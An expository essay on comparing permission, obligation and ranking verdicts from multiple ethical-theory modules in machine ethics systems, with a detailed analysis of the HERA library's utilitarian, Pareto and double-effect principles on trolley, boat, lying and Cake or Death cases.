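# Comparing permissions, obligations and rankings from different ethical theories in machine ethics systems

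## Kinds of moral verdict and how they can be compared

Machine ethics research tries to build AI systems whose choices take moral considerations into account. One problem is that philosophers have not settled which moral theory is correct. Consequentialists judge an act by how good its consequences are. Deontologists hold that some duties and prohibitions bind an agent even when breaking them would produce a better result. Some designers respond by programming several theories into one system. Each theory or principle has its own theory module, which evaluates the options by that theory or principle alone, and the system then checks whether the modules agree.

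Checking whether modules disagree is difficult because they often return different kinds of output. Suppose a system advises a doctor who has heard of an epidemic in a remote village. She can travel there herself (option A), send a consignment of medicine (option B) or do nothing (option C). One module estimates the good that each option would do at 10, 9 and 0, and ranks them in that order. Another module, which works from a list of duties, permits A and B and forbids C. With the same two theories, whether the system finds a disagreement about B depends on how the programmer interprets the ranking. A programmer who treats everything below the top as wrong will log a disagreement, since B is ranked second, but one who leaves the ranking as it is will find no conflict with a permission to send the medicine.

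### Verdict types and the links between them

These definitions assume that the options are mutually exclusive and that the agent must take exactly one, with doing nothing counted as an option. A ranking orders the options from better to worse, with ties allowed. A score gives each option a number, which shows how far apart the options are as well as their order. For example, scores of 10, 9 and 0 for options A, B and C show that A and B are close together and C is far behind, whereas a ranking shows only the order. A permission marks an option as one that the agent may take, and the options that a module permits in a given choice make up its permitted set. A prohibition rules an option out. An obligation picks out the option that the agent must take. A module abstains when its theory does not apply to the choice or cannot decide it. One theory can supply several of these verdict types.

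Permission, prohibition and obligation can each be defined in terms of the others. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with these notions, usually starts from obligation. An act is then impermissible if omitting it is obligatory, permissible if omitting it is not obligatory, and optional if neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the traditional classification that goes with these definitions, in which every act is exactly one of obligatory, optional or impermissible.

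When the listed options are mutually exclusive, an option is forbidden if it is outside the permitted set. It is obligatory if it is the only member of the set, because the module then forbids every alternative. If the permitted set is {A, B}, the doctor must do A or B, but neither is obligatory by itself.

This threefold classification relies on the substantive assumption that obligations never conflict, meaning that an act and its omission are never both obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on deontic logic shows that the classification holds if and only if this assumption does. A module whose rules can conflict may violate the assumption, and its output will then need some repair to fit the classification.

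### Weak and strong permission

Another module contains a single rule, that the doctor must keep her promises. She has promised her patients at home not to leave town, so the module forbids A but gives no verdict on B or C. A rule like this is a forbidden-only constraint. Does it permit the doctor to do nothing?

A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition, whereas a strong permission needs a norm that explicitly allows the act. (*Obligation Free Choice and the Logic of Weakest Permissions* credits the explicit sense to the logician Georg Henrik von Wright, writing in 1963.) The promise module's permitted set is {B, C} on the weak reading but empty on the strong one, since the module contains no norm that allows anything. A system that accepted only strong permissions, and treated every other option as forbidden, would report that promise-keeping rules out all three options, which nobody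 who wrote the rule intended. Designers therefore more or less have to read such modules weakly, which means that "permitted" covers both the options that some norm expressly allows and the options that no rule mentions.

Even the weak reading gets into difficulty when rules collide. Governatori (2024), in *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable*, takes an example from the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship that the Italian government banned by decree in 2019 from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone. Maritime law obliges a ship near a vessel in distress to assist it. Maritime law also provides that a ship with permission to refrain from assisting must alert the authorities and keep clear of the area. Put a migrant boat in distress close to the Sea Watch 3, and one norm requires assistance while another forbids it. Suppose that neither norm prevails. If the clash defeats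 both obligations, and a defeated obligation leaves a weak permission behind, then the ship had permission to refrain, had to keep clear, and broke the rules by staying. If nothing at all follows from the clash, no duty to keep clear arises. (An Italian tribunal held that maritime law prevailed in the actual case, though scholars of maritime law disputed the proper course.)

Governatori then proves that several standard methods of automated reasoning fail to yield weak permission for either act in this conflict. He treats an act as weakly permitted when no obligation to omit it can be derived. He writes the conflict as a pair of rules: assisting is obligatory unless not assisting is, and not assisting is obligatory unless assisting is. One method, stable semantics, looks for self-consistent ways of completing such a program and finds two here. Assisting is obligatory and weakly permitted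 in one, and not assisting is obligatory and weakly permitted in the other. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both, so it accepts neither weak permission. Another method, well-founded semantics, leaves both obligations undefined, and therefore both weak permissions too. A programmer who expected conflicting obligations to leave the ship free to do either would get neither permission from these methods.

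### Dilemmas and gaps

Some philosophers think that moral duties can genuinely conflict, and that a faithful module ought to report it when they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* describes a genuine dilemma as a situation in which an agent is required to do each of two acts and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. The hardest example to explain away comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses.

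In *Two types of moral dilemmas*, Vallentyne (1989) distinguishes obligation dilemmas, in which more than one act is obligatory, from prohibition dilemmas, in which no feasible act is permissible. He thinks the case against the possibility of obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against the possibility of prohibition dilemmas. A prohibition dilemma is a moral dilemma in the strict sense, in which the module forbids every option and its permitted set is empty.

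Translating verdicts into permitted sets erases Vallentyne's distinction. If saving the first child is obligatory, then saving the second and refusing to choose are both forbidden. If saving the second child is also obligatory, then saving the first is forbidden too, and the permitted set is empty. Inferring that the alternatives to an obligatory act are forbidden relies on a principle of deontic logic, that whatever an obligatory act necessarily brings with it is obligatory too. Someone who rejects this principle can hold that both acts are obligatory and neither is forbidden. A permitted set cannot represent that position, because an option counts as obligatory only when it is the only one in the set.

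Those who deny that moral dilemmas exist would program Sophie's case differently. They think she has a single disjunctive requirement, to save one child or the other, so the permitted set has two members. The same case therefore yields either no permitted options or two, depending on the logic the designer chooses, even if views about the children stay the same.

Some modules can never return an empty set of permitted acts. *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes a theory on which an act is required only if the reasons for it are stronger than the reasons for competing acts. Two competing acts cannot both have the stronger reasons, so this theory excludes dilemmas. A theory with absolute prohibitions can allow dilemmas, depending on how it accommodates those prohibitions. In the doctor's case, the promise excludes A. If one rule also forbids exporting medicine and another forbids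 standing by while people die, she has no permitted option left.

An abstention can look like a dilemma in the data. A theory may be unable, even in principle, to determine what an agent should do in some situation, a failure that the philosopher Thomas E. Hill, Jr. calls a "gap". A module with a gap forbids nothing, but a program that stores permitted sets as lists could easily write an empty list for both a gap and a dilemma. It would then count a theory that does not apply as one on which every option is wrong, and any test for shared options would report a clash with every other module.

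### Maximizing, satisficing and scalar consequentialism

Rankings have the opposite problem. They don't separate permitted options from forbidden ones, so someone has to draw that line. Consequentialists have mostly drawn it at the top, as in maximizing consequentialism, which permits only options with the best consequences. The doctor's permitted set is then {A}. Sending the medicine does nine tenths as much good as A, but it is forbidden, as is doing nothing.

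Many people find this too demanding. If the doctor risks her life by going to the village, they would call it admirable but not her duty. Philosophers call acts that are good beyond what is required supererogatory. J. O. Urmson opened the modern discussion in 1958 with cases such as a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade to save others (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supererogation*, 2002). He objected that sorting acts into the obligatory, the permitted or indifferent, and the prohibited leaves no place for an act that is good to do but not bad to omit. Philosophers still disagree about the definition, including whether the act must require a sacrifice from the agent. One suggestion is "good to do but not wrong not to do", which combines a term for value ("good") with a term for duty ("wrong").

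A system can represent that mixture only if it keeps both the permitted set and the ranking. The permitted set {A, B} doesn't distinguish going to the village from sending medicine. The ranking places going above sending medicine, but doesn't show that going is more than the doctor's duty requires.

Satisficing consequentialism makes room for supererogation by requiring only consequences that are good enough. With a threshold of 5, the permitted set is {A, B}, and A is the better of the two. *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* (Norcross 2006) describes versions in which the threshold varies with the sacrifice involved, so that a doctor may stay at home if helping the villagers means risking her life, but not if she could save them by posting a box of tablets. With a fixed threshold, a satisficing module forbids every option when all of them score below 5, which creates a strict dilemma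 unless its designer adds a clause permitting the best available option. A maximizing module with a complete ranking of finitely many options avoids this problem because it always permits at least one.

Norcross thinks consequentialists should not draw a line between permissible and impermissible options. On his view, scalar consequentialism, options are better or worse than one another by some amount, depending on their consequences, and there is no further fact about which is right or required. The doctor's options are therefore neither forbidden nor permissible on this view.

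Norcross's main argument is that the line between right and wrong has no significance of its own. Suppose that duty requires a gift of $10,000 to charity. Smith is wavering between $10,000 and $9,000, and Jones between $9,000 and $7,999. If the step from wrong to right has any significance of its own, it should offset at least a small difference in the good done, and persuading Smith to give the larger amount should matter more than persuading Jones. But persuading Jones would add $1,001 and persuading Smith only $1,000, and Norcross argues that no utilitarian would put Smith first. He adds that any threshold is arbitrary, including the maximum. People honour the winner of a race far more than the runner-up, but they also give medals to the top three, and he regards both practices as conventions. Similarly, in the doctor's case, A and B differ by one point and B and C by nine, yet maximizing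 draws its only line between A and B.

Norcross concedes that this argument does not apply to deontologists, because their categories mostly do not come in degrees. Keeping a promise differs in kind from breaking it, even when the two acts are otherwise very similar. The promise module therefore has a natural place to draw the line between right and wrong, unlike the module that adds up benefits.

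An obvious objection to the scalar view is that a moral theory must tell agents what to do. Norcross answers that this demand is ambiguous. If guiding action means telling people what they ought to do, the objection assumes the point in dispute. If it means giving them reasons, the scalar view meets the demand, since the fact that one act is better than another is a reason to prefer it, and the bigger the difference, the stronger the reason. His judgment that cauliflower is better for him than pizza guides what he eats in this way, though it is not a command. Lawlor (2009), in *The rejection of scalar consequentialism*, grants that a scalar theory can guide action to an extent but thinks Norcross underrates what is lost without the word "ought". He also sees no problem in deriving right and wrong from something that comes in degrees. He thinks the argument that the line between right and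 wrong marks no significant difference shows only that consequentialists do not care about permissibility.

Norcross's answer seems good enough for a machine that only has to act. A robot with a scalar module can always carry out the top-ranked option, and it will then behave exactly as a maximizer does. But it still does not forbid B, and a comparison between theories depends on what each one forbids. People had told Norcross that utilitarians need an account of right action so that their verdicts can be compared with those of deontologists, and he replied that this requirement begs the question against him. His reply is fair as philosophy, but it leaves the designer of a multi-theory system with a module that produces no set of permitted options. It also contradicts the claim, discussed later with the case of Betty, that every theory must at least sort options into permitted and forbidden.

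Later work has made the choice between the maximizing, satisficing and scalar views less stark. Norcross (2020), in *Morality by degrees*, brings back words like "right" and "permissible" with meanings that vary by context, though he still keeps them out of the theory's foundations. Chappell (2020), in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good*, argues that the core insights of the three views do not conflict. If either is right, one ranking can properly yield several sets of permitted options, so the label "permitted" is incomplete until the designer states which standard it refers to.

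### What conversion loses and what it invents

Turning a ranking into a permitted set loses information, and some of that loss can be counted. Three options have 13 possible rankings if ties are allowed, but only 7 non-empty permitted sets. Maximizing gives {A} for three different rankings, those with A on top and B above C, C above B, or B and C tied, so the ranking cannot be recovered from {A} alone. Turning scores into a permitted set loses more. Maximizing gives {A} for the doctor's scores of 10, 9 and 0, and also for 10, 0 and 0. Satisficing can keep A and B together, but only by adding a threshold that the scores do not contain. A threshold of 5 gives {A, B}, 9.5 gives {A}, and 11 gives the empty set.

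To convert permissions into a ranking, a program has to add information. Given the permitted set {A, B}, it can rank A and B equally, above C, but the module reported only that both were permitted, and A could still be much better than B. The result is worse for the promise module. Its reconstructed ranking puts B and C equally above A, so a rule about promises makes sending medicine and doing nothing equally good. Coding permitted as 1 and forbidden as 0 adds not only these ties but also numerical distances between the permitted and forbidden options.

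Because the scalar view forbids nothing, a programmer may be tempted to give it the permitted set {A, B, C}. This would distort the view too, by presenting C as acceptable when the view places it ten points below A.

Some formats discard less information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentialism describes a contrastive version of the theory, on which someone ought to give $1,000 to charity rather than $100, but not rather than $10,000. Similarly, the doctor ought to send medicine rather than do nothing, but not rather than travel. Verdicts about pairs preserve the whole ranking and still use the word "ought". A module that returns only a permitted set can give these verdicts only for pairs with one option inside the set and one outside it. If the set is {A, B}, it follows that the doctor ought to choose B rather than C, but nothing follows about A against B.

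### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest measure of disagreement between two modules is the number of options that one permits and the other forbids. A second test is whether there is any option that both modules permit. If there is none, the verdicts are incompatible, because no choice satisfies both. If the permitted sets differ but share at least one option, the modules differ only in strictness. A third measure uses rankings instead of labels. It is the number of pairs of options that the modules rank in opposite order, excluding any pair that either module ranks equally.

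Applying this to the doctor's case requires some of the conversions just criticised. The table shows the scalar view as permitting everything, and the promise rule as permitting B and C and ranking both above A. The maximizing, satisficing and scalar modules keep their shared ranking of A above B above C.

| Modules compared | Options labelled differently | Options that both permit | Pairs in opposite order |
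|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizing and satisficing | 1 (B) | A | 0 |
| Maximizing and scalar | 2 (B, C) | A | 0 |
| Satisficing and scalar | 1 (C) | A, B | 0 |
| Maximizing and promise rule | 3 (A, B, C) | none | 2 |
| Satisficing and promise rule | 2 (A, C) | B | 2 |
| Scalar and promise rule | 1 (A) | B, C | 2 |

The label and order counts give different results about which modules are close. The scalar view has one label difference from the promise rule and two from maximizing consequentialism. But its ordering matches that of maximizing consequentialism and conflicts with the promise rule's on two of three pairs. The order count is more believable here because the maximizing and scalar modules assign identical values to every option. Their two label differences both come from recording "forbids nothing" as "permits everything".

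For an agent who has to act, the options that both modules permit may matter more than the number of labels or pairs on which the modules differ. The satisficing module and the promise rule differ on two labels and two pairs, but the doctor can satisfy both by sending the medicine. By the definition, this is a difference in strictness, although neither module is stricter overall because neither set of permitted options contains the other. If a maximizing module replaces the satisficing one, no option satisfies both modules, even though the values and the number of reversed pairs are unchanged.

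The order count can also contain artefacts. If a program discards the satisficing module's scores and rebuilds a ranking from {A, B}, then A and B tie, and the number of pairs reversed relative to the promise rule drops from two to one, leaving only A and C.

Modules that rank options differently can also give them identical labels, depending on where the line for permissibility is drawn. Suppose another consequentialist module values A at 9, B at 10 and C at 0, perhaps because it gives more weight to the doctor's own safety. Its values for A and B each differ from the original module's by one point, which reverses the ranking of those two options. With a threshold of 5, both modules permit A and B, and all their labels match. If both maximize, the original permits only A and the other permits only B, so two labels differ and the verdicts are incompatible.

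An abstaining module produces no labels, permitted set or ranking, so all three measures are undefined for it. A system that records them as zero wrongly treats the abstention as agreement.

To determine whether any option is acceptable on all its theories, a system with more than two modules has to intersect all their permitted sets at once, because comparing modules in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose one module permits A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C. Each pair of modules has an option in common, but no option is in all three sets.

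## HERA: three principles that label options permissible or forbidden

HERA (hybrid ethical reasoning agents) is a software library that lets a robot judge the same choice by several ethical principles. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) presents the library and a prototype robot, IMMANUEL, which explains its verdicts to people. Each principle is a logical formula. A program takes a description of the situation, checks whether the formula is true of an action, and labels the action permissible or forbidden accordingly.

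Every theory module in HERA labels options permissible or forbidden, so a designer can compare the permitted sets without converting any rankings. That conversion is already built partly into the definition of each principle and partly into the description of the situation, which a person has to write.

Lindner and colleagues include several principles because they expect more people to accept an action that more principles permit. They also think a robot can hesitate and ask someone when its principles give different verdicts. Both ideas depend on what counts as a difference between verdicts. Their worked examples use a utilitarian principle, a Pareto principle and the principle of double effect. The library also contains a do-no-harm principle, and *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018) later added a Kantian one.

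### Causal agency models

HERA describes a choice with a causal agency model. The model contains actions, consequences, equations that link them, what the agent intends by each action, utilities for actions and consequences, and the available options. Actions and consequences are true-or-false variables. Each option makes exactly one action true, and refraining has its own action variable.

In the runaway trolley case, a trolley is about to run over five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The model has two actions, throwing the switch and refraining, and two consequences, the death of the one and the death of the five. One equation makes the single death true exactly when the bystander throws the switch, and the other makes the five deaths true exactly when she does not. The equations may not be circular, so a program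 can always compute the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on the action.

The designer chooses the utilities, which are whole numbers. Here the single death has a utility of −1 and the five deaths have a utility of −5. Lindner and colleagues also assign utilities to deaths that do not happen, +1 for the one and +5 for the five. The bystander who throws the switch intends the five to survive.

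The models also use a "but-for" definition of causation, in which one thing causes another if both are true and the second would have been false without the first. To test this, the program sets the first variable to false, overriding any equation that normally sets it, and recomputes everything that depends on it. By this test, throwing the switch causes the one death and the five survivals. Refraining causes nothing, because it appears in no equation. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (Lindner and Möllney, 2019) explains that this is deliberate, since it lets a model distinguish causing harm from letting it happen.

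The survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes HERA as unusually flexible but raises the concern that a human has to build these causal models in advance and that the robot cannot revise them when its surroundings change. This also matters for comparing theories, because all the modules use the same model, and small choices in it can change some modules' verdicts but not others'.

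### The three permissibility tests

The utilitarian principle, a form of maximizing consequentialism, permits an option if and only if no alternative has a higher total utility. An option's total is the sum of the utilities of everything that holds in it, including the non-occurrence of deaths or other harms. The module computes this total for every option, but the verdict does not include it.

In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) apply HERA's approach to sequences of actions. Their utilitarian principle still maximizes, permitting a plan only if it ends in one of the best states the agent could have reached. They prove that checking this is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Most of the difficulty comes from comparing the plan with everything else the agent might have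 done.

The Pareto principle permits every option that no alternative dominates. One option dominates another if it has all the other's good consequences, has no bad consequence that the other lacks, and either has an additional good consequence or avoids one of the other's bad ones. The principle uses only the sign of each utility and does not add utilities up, so its verdict would be the same if the trolley threatened five million people and the sidetrack still held one.

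The principle of double effect has its roots in Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad consequences, as *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) explains. HERA permits an action by this principle if it meets five conditions:

1. The act itself has a utility of zero or more.
2. The agent intends no consequence with a negative utility.
3. The agent intends at least one consequence with a positive utility.
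4. No negative consequence is a but-for cause of a positive one.
5. The consequences that the act causes have a total utility above zero.

Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel call the last condition a weaker form of utilitarianism because it does not require the best outcome. It resembles satisficing with a threshold just above zero. None of the five conditions involves comparing the action with its alternatives, so an action can pass when a far better one is available, and it is possible for every action to fail.

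### Results for the trolley, the boat and the lie

The second example is an overloaded boat that is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, he will die and the other three will live. If they don't, all four will drown. The model has three consequences: the boat sinks, the biggest person dies, and the other three die. The biggest person dies whether or not the crew throw him overboard. His death counts −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the other three count −3 in total and their survival +3.

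In the third example, a care robot looks after an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will go to the junkyard unless it motivates him. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, and the exercise makes him healthy (+5). Without the lie, he stays unhealthy (−5).

Lindner and colleagues write out the totals only for the trolley. The other totals in the table are sums of the utilities they assign.

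| Case | Option | Total utility | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Throw the switch | 4 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Trolley | Refrain | −4 | forbidden | permitted | not applicable |
| Boat | Throw the man overboard | 2 | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| Boat | Refrain | −4 | forbidden | forbidden | not applicable |
| Lying | Lie | 4 | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
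| Lying | Refrain | −5 | forbidden | permitted | not applicable |

(The paper gives no utility to the absence of a false belief. Setting it at +1 would raise the last total to −4 and change no verdict.)

The Pareto principle permits both options in the trolley case because each option kills someone whom the other would spare. In the boat case, it permits only throwing the man overboard, since he dies either way and throwing him overboard saves the other three. In the lying case, lying brings health but also a false belief that honesty would avoid, so neither option dominates and the principle permits both.

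Double effect permits throwing the switch because the death on the sidetrack does nothing to save the five. They would survive even if the sidetrack were empty. The lie fails only the fourth condition, because Mr. Smith's false belief makes him healthy.

The verdict on the boat rests on two causal claims. Throwing the man overboard does not count as a cause of his death, because he would have drowned anyway. His death also does not save the others, because in the equations the boat stays afloat as a result of the crew throwing him, whether or not he then dies. This verdict is more surprising, since throwing a man into the sea to save his companions looks like using him as a means.

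A slightly different model would reverse this verdict. If the designer added a consequence "the man is overboard", gave it a negative utility, and made the ship's staying afloat depend on it, a bad consequence would be a means to a good one, and condition 4 would forbid the act. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel model the footbridge version of the trolley problem in roughly this way. Someone can stop the trolley only by pushing a big man onto the track, and in their equations the trolley stops because he is lying there dead. Double effect forbids the push, both because his death is a means and because they assign the push itself a negative utility. Lindner and Möllney point out that a moral judgment depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the principle.

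The zero point of the utility scale can also change whether an option is permissible. Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, use the same trolley and boat models and note that survival could have a utility of 0, since it leaves people no better off than before. They add that their findings do not depend on this choice. This holds for the utilitarian and Pareto principles, the only two they use, but not for double effect. If survival has a utility of 0, the bystander no longer intends anything of positive utility, and the consequences she causes add up to −1, so conditions 3 and 5 forbid throwing the switch.

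The lying case has a similar problem. Lindner and colleagues attach the −1 to the false belief, but mention that a deontologist could attach it to the act of lying instead. Double effect would still forbid the lie, now by condition 1. But their Pareto test compares only consequences. If the −1 moves to the act and the belief becomes neutral, lying no longer has any bad consequences, so it dominates honesty and the Pareto principle forbids the robot to refrain from lying, even though the change was meant to express a stricter view of it.

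### Which of these disagreements are clashes

Lindner and colleagues do not sort their results by kind of disagreement, but this is easy to do by listing the options each module permits in their table. In the boat case, the modules agree. All three permit throwing the man overboard, two forbid refraining, and the double effect module gives no verdict on refraining.

In the trolley case, the utilitarian principle is stricter than the Pareto principle because it forbids refraining, which the Pareto principle permits. All three principles permit throwing the switch, so a bystander who throws it satisfies all of them.

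Utilitarianism and double effect conflict only in the lying case. The utilitarian principle permits only lying, which double effect forbids. The verdicts are incompatible however one interprets "not applicable" for refraining, because no interpretation makes lying permissible under double effect.

Other principles from the same research group conflict more sharply over the trolley case. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel find that do-no-harm forbids diverting the trolley and permits doing nothing, the reverse of the utilitarian verdict. They also define a principle modelled on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to fail to prevent avoidable harm. It permits no plan in the trolley case, because every plan leads to deaths that another plan would avoid. The same story and utilities can produce a difference in strictness, an incompatibility or a strict moral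 dilemma, depending on which modules the designer installs.

### Why the utilitarian and Pareto principles cannot clash

The paper's definitions imply that the utilitarian and Pareto principles can never produce an incompatibility, though Lindner and colleagues do not prove this.

If option X dominates option Y, then X has every good consequence that Y has, and Y has every bad consequence that X has. In addition, X has a good consequence that Y lacks, or Y has a bad one that X lacks. X therefore has a higher total utility than Y, so Y cannot have the highest total. This means that an option with the highest total is never dominated, and the Pareto principle permits every option that the utilitarian principle permits.

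Since the list of options is finite, at least one has the highest total, and both modules always permit it. If both use the same utilities, they can differ only in strictness, and the utilitarian module is always the stricter one.

Kuhnert and colleagues state this relation without proof and note that it does not hold in reverse. They nevertheless say that the two principles conflict whenever their permitted sets differ. Lindner and colleagues cite Kuhnert's study as showing that the principles disagree in exactly the cases that people rate as morally difficult, and give this as a reason to include both.

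The study divides dilemmas into two types. In Type 1, acting harms people who would otherwise have been safe. Examples are the trolley case and a pregnancy case in which treating a woman saves her triplets but kills her. In Type 2, acting harms only people whom inaction would also have harmed, as in the boat case. The study also analyzes a Type 2 case about shooting down a hijacked airplane, but the reported experiment doesn't include it. Sixty people recruited online saw the trolley, pregnancy and boat cases in pairs and said which decision in each pair was harder. They split evenly between the trolley and pregnancy cases. They chose the pregnancy case over the boat case by 38 to 22, and the trolley case over the boat case by 44 to 16.

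People thus found cases harder when the modules differed in strictness. The utilitarian principle requires action in every one of these dilemmas, so its verdict doesn't distinguish the hard cases from the easy one. Only the Pareto principle's verdict varies, permitting one option in the boat case and two in the others. A simpler explanation is that people find a choice harder when each option hurts someone whom the other would have spared. Kuhnert and colleagues come close to this when they say that moral conflict arises from endangering some people to save others.

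The word "exactly" also overstates the evidence, since the boat was the only easy case in the experiment. Participants also rated the difficulty of the dilemma they had picked on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly. The paper reports the 38 to 22 split as significant at the .05 level, but recalculating the exact two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above that threshold. The trolley result is much stronger. Kuhnert and colleagues ask for a replication with balanced materials and more participants. In a summary published a year later, *Causal Structure of Moral Dilemmas Predicts Perceived Difficulty of Making a Decision* (2018), they describe a 60-person experiment with the same three dilemmas and still treat different permitted sets as a conflict.

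### Counting permissions when a principle does not apply

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an action is more widely acceptable if it passes more principles, so it is natural to count how many modules permit each option, though HERA itself does not choose by majority vote. Anyone counting this way has to decide how to count "not applicable", and the paper supports three different answers.

The paper's table marks refraining as "not applicable" under double effect in all three dilemmas. Lindner and colleagues explain that refraining has no direct consequences in their models, so applying the principle to it makes no sense. But they later write that refraining from lying is permissible because it has no consequences, and that double effect also permits refraining in the trolley case.

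Applying the five conditions literally gives a third answer. In HERA, an agent can intend a consequence only if the action influences it. Refraining influences nothing, so the agent cannot intend anything good by it, and condition 3 fails. Refraining also causes nothing, so the total in condition 5, which must be above zero, is presumably zero. Lindner and Möllney describe HERA as permitting an action if and only if the situation satisfies the principle, so a program that follows this rule with no exception for refraining should return "forbidden".

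The do-no-harm principle, by contrast, permits refraining in the trolley case because refraining causes no harm. That same fact makes the other principle inapplicable.

The next table uses the paper's verdicts to count permissions under each reading. The counts themselves do not appear in the paper. In the last column, the count for refraining does not include the module.

| Option | Read as permitted | Read as forbidden | Read as an abstention |
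|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: throw the switch | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trolley: refrain | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Boat: throw the man overboard | 3 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Boat: refrain | 1 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Lying: lie | 2 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Lying: refrain | 2 | 1 | 1 of 2 |

Acting ranks first in the trolley and boat cases whichever of the three readings the designer chooses. In the lying case, the first reading gives a tie, and lying ranks first under the other two.

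The second reading is questionable. If double effect forbids both lying and refraining, it adds nothing to either count, so its objection to lying no longer affects the result. The Pareto principle permits both options and adds one to each. The utilitarian module therefore decides the vote alone, although the score of two to one suggests that more than one principle decided it. Treating "not applicable" as an abstention matches the table most closely, but it means that refraining can get at most two votes, while lying could have got three.

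In any such vote between two options with unequal totals, the Pareto module permits either both options or only the one with the higher total. Its vote therefore either favors neither option or repeats the utilitarian vote, so installing both modules does not give a designer a second opinion.

Replacing the Pareto principle with do-no-harm changes the outcome. Do-no-harm forbids the lie, because it causes a false belief, and permits refraining. Only one of the three principles then permits lying, however "not applicable" is interpreted. If "not applicable" means permitted, two principles permit refraining, so the robot should be honest. It should also be honest if "not applicable" counts as an abstention, because one of the two remaining principles permits refraining, compared with one of three for lying. If "not applicable" means forbidden, each option has one permission and the robot should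 toss a coin.

Some later definitions leave less room for "not applicable". *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* restates the double-effect conditions for a system called Juno. One condition uses a total that covers every consequence that holds, whether or not the action causes it. Refraining in the trolley case then has a negative total, so this condition forbids it. Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier instead make "undetermined" a separate verdict.

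### Cake or Death: uncertainty about what is good

Lindner and colleagues also consider a robot that does not know the utilities because it is unsure what people value. Their example is Cake or Death, a puzzle from work by Stuart Armstrong. The robot can bake a cake or kill three people, and it does not know which of these is good. Four causal agency models represent its uncertainty, one for each combination of cakes and deaths being good or bad, and each model has a probability. A cake is worth +1 or −1, and the three deaths are worth +3 or −3.

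The robot starts with a probability of 0.25 for each model and learns by watching people. It assumes that someone will praise a thing with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.2 if it is not, and will sanction a thing with probability 0.8 if it is bad and 0.2 if it is not. When the robot sees someone praise a cake, it multiplies each model's probability by 0.8 if the cake is good under that model and by 0.2 if it is not, then rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives 0.10, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.40. The last column shows the probabilities after the robot also sees someone sanction a death.

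| Model | Utility of baking, killing | Utilitarian permits | Double effect permits | Pareto permits | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | −1, −3 | baking | neither | both | 0.16 |
| M2 | +1, −3 | baking | baking | baking | 0.64 |
| M3 | −1, +3 | killing | killing | killing | 0.04 |
| M4 | +1, +3 | killing | both | both | 0.16 |

In M1, double effect forbids both options. Baking and killing are both bad there, so the robot has nothing good to intend and causes no net good either way. This is a strict moral dilemma for that module, and it makes double effect incompatible with the other two principles. The utilitarian module still permits baking because it maximizes utility and baking is the less bad option. M1 does not include refraining as an option, but if a designer added it, the question of what "not applicable" means would arise again.

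Lindner and colleagues combine the verdicts with the probabilities by defining the belief in an action's permissibility as the total probability of the models in which a given principle permits it. The utilitarian principle permits baking in M1 and M2, so the belief in its permissibility is 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. The other figures are calculated the same way.

| Principle | Baking, at the start | Killing, at the start | Baking, after both observations | Killing, after both observations |
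|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.36 |

Lindner and colleagues conclude that the three principles agree after both observations. Under all three, baking is indeed more likely to be permissible than killing, but the figures can't be meaningfully compared or averaged across principles.

All three modules use the same probabilities, including a 0.20 chance that deaths are good. The Pareto module's figure for killing is 0.36 because it includes another 0.16 from M1, in which deaths are bad. The Pareto principle permits killing there because baking has a bad consequence of its own. The principle is more lenient than the others, so the module's figures are higher for both actions, even before the robot has observed anything.

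The sum of a principle's two figures is the expected number of options it permits, which shows how lenient it is. The utilitarian principle permits exactly one option in each model here, so its sum is always 1 and its figures also give the probability that each action is obligatory. The Pareto principle's sum is 1.50 at the start and 1.32 at the end. If someone recorded a scalar module as permitting everything, it would score 1.00 for both baking and killing, whatever the robot observed.

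The match between utilitarianism and double effect is partly a coincidence. Their permitted sets are the same only in M2 and M3, which have a combined probability of 0.68. Of the two, only the utilitarian principle permits baking in M1, and only double effect permits it in M4. M1 and M4 happen to have the same probability, so the differences cancel. If sanctions were a little more reliable than praise, say 0.9 and 0.1 in place of 0.8 and 0.2, the belief that baking is permissible would be 0.90 for the utilitarian principle and 0.80 for double effect.

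The degrees of belief also don't measure how much is at stake. After both observations, baking has an expected utility of +0.6 and killing has one of −1.8, but the belief that killing is permissible would still be 0.20 if there were three thousand victims.

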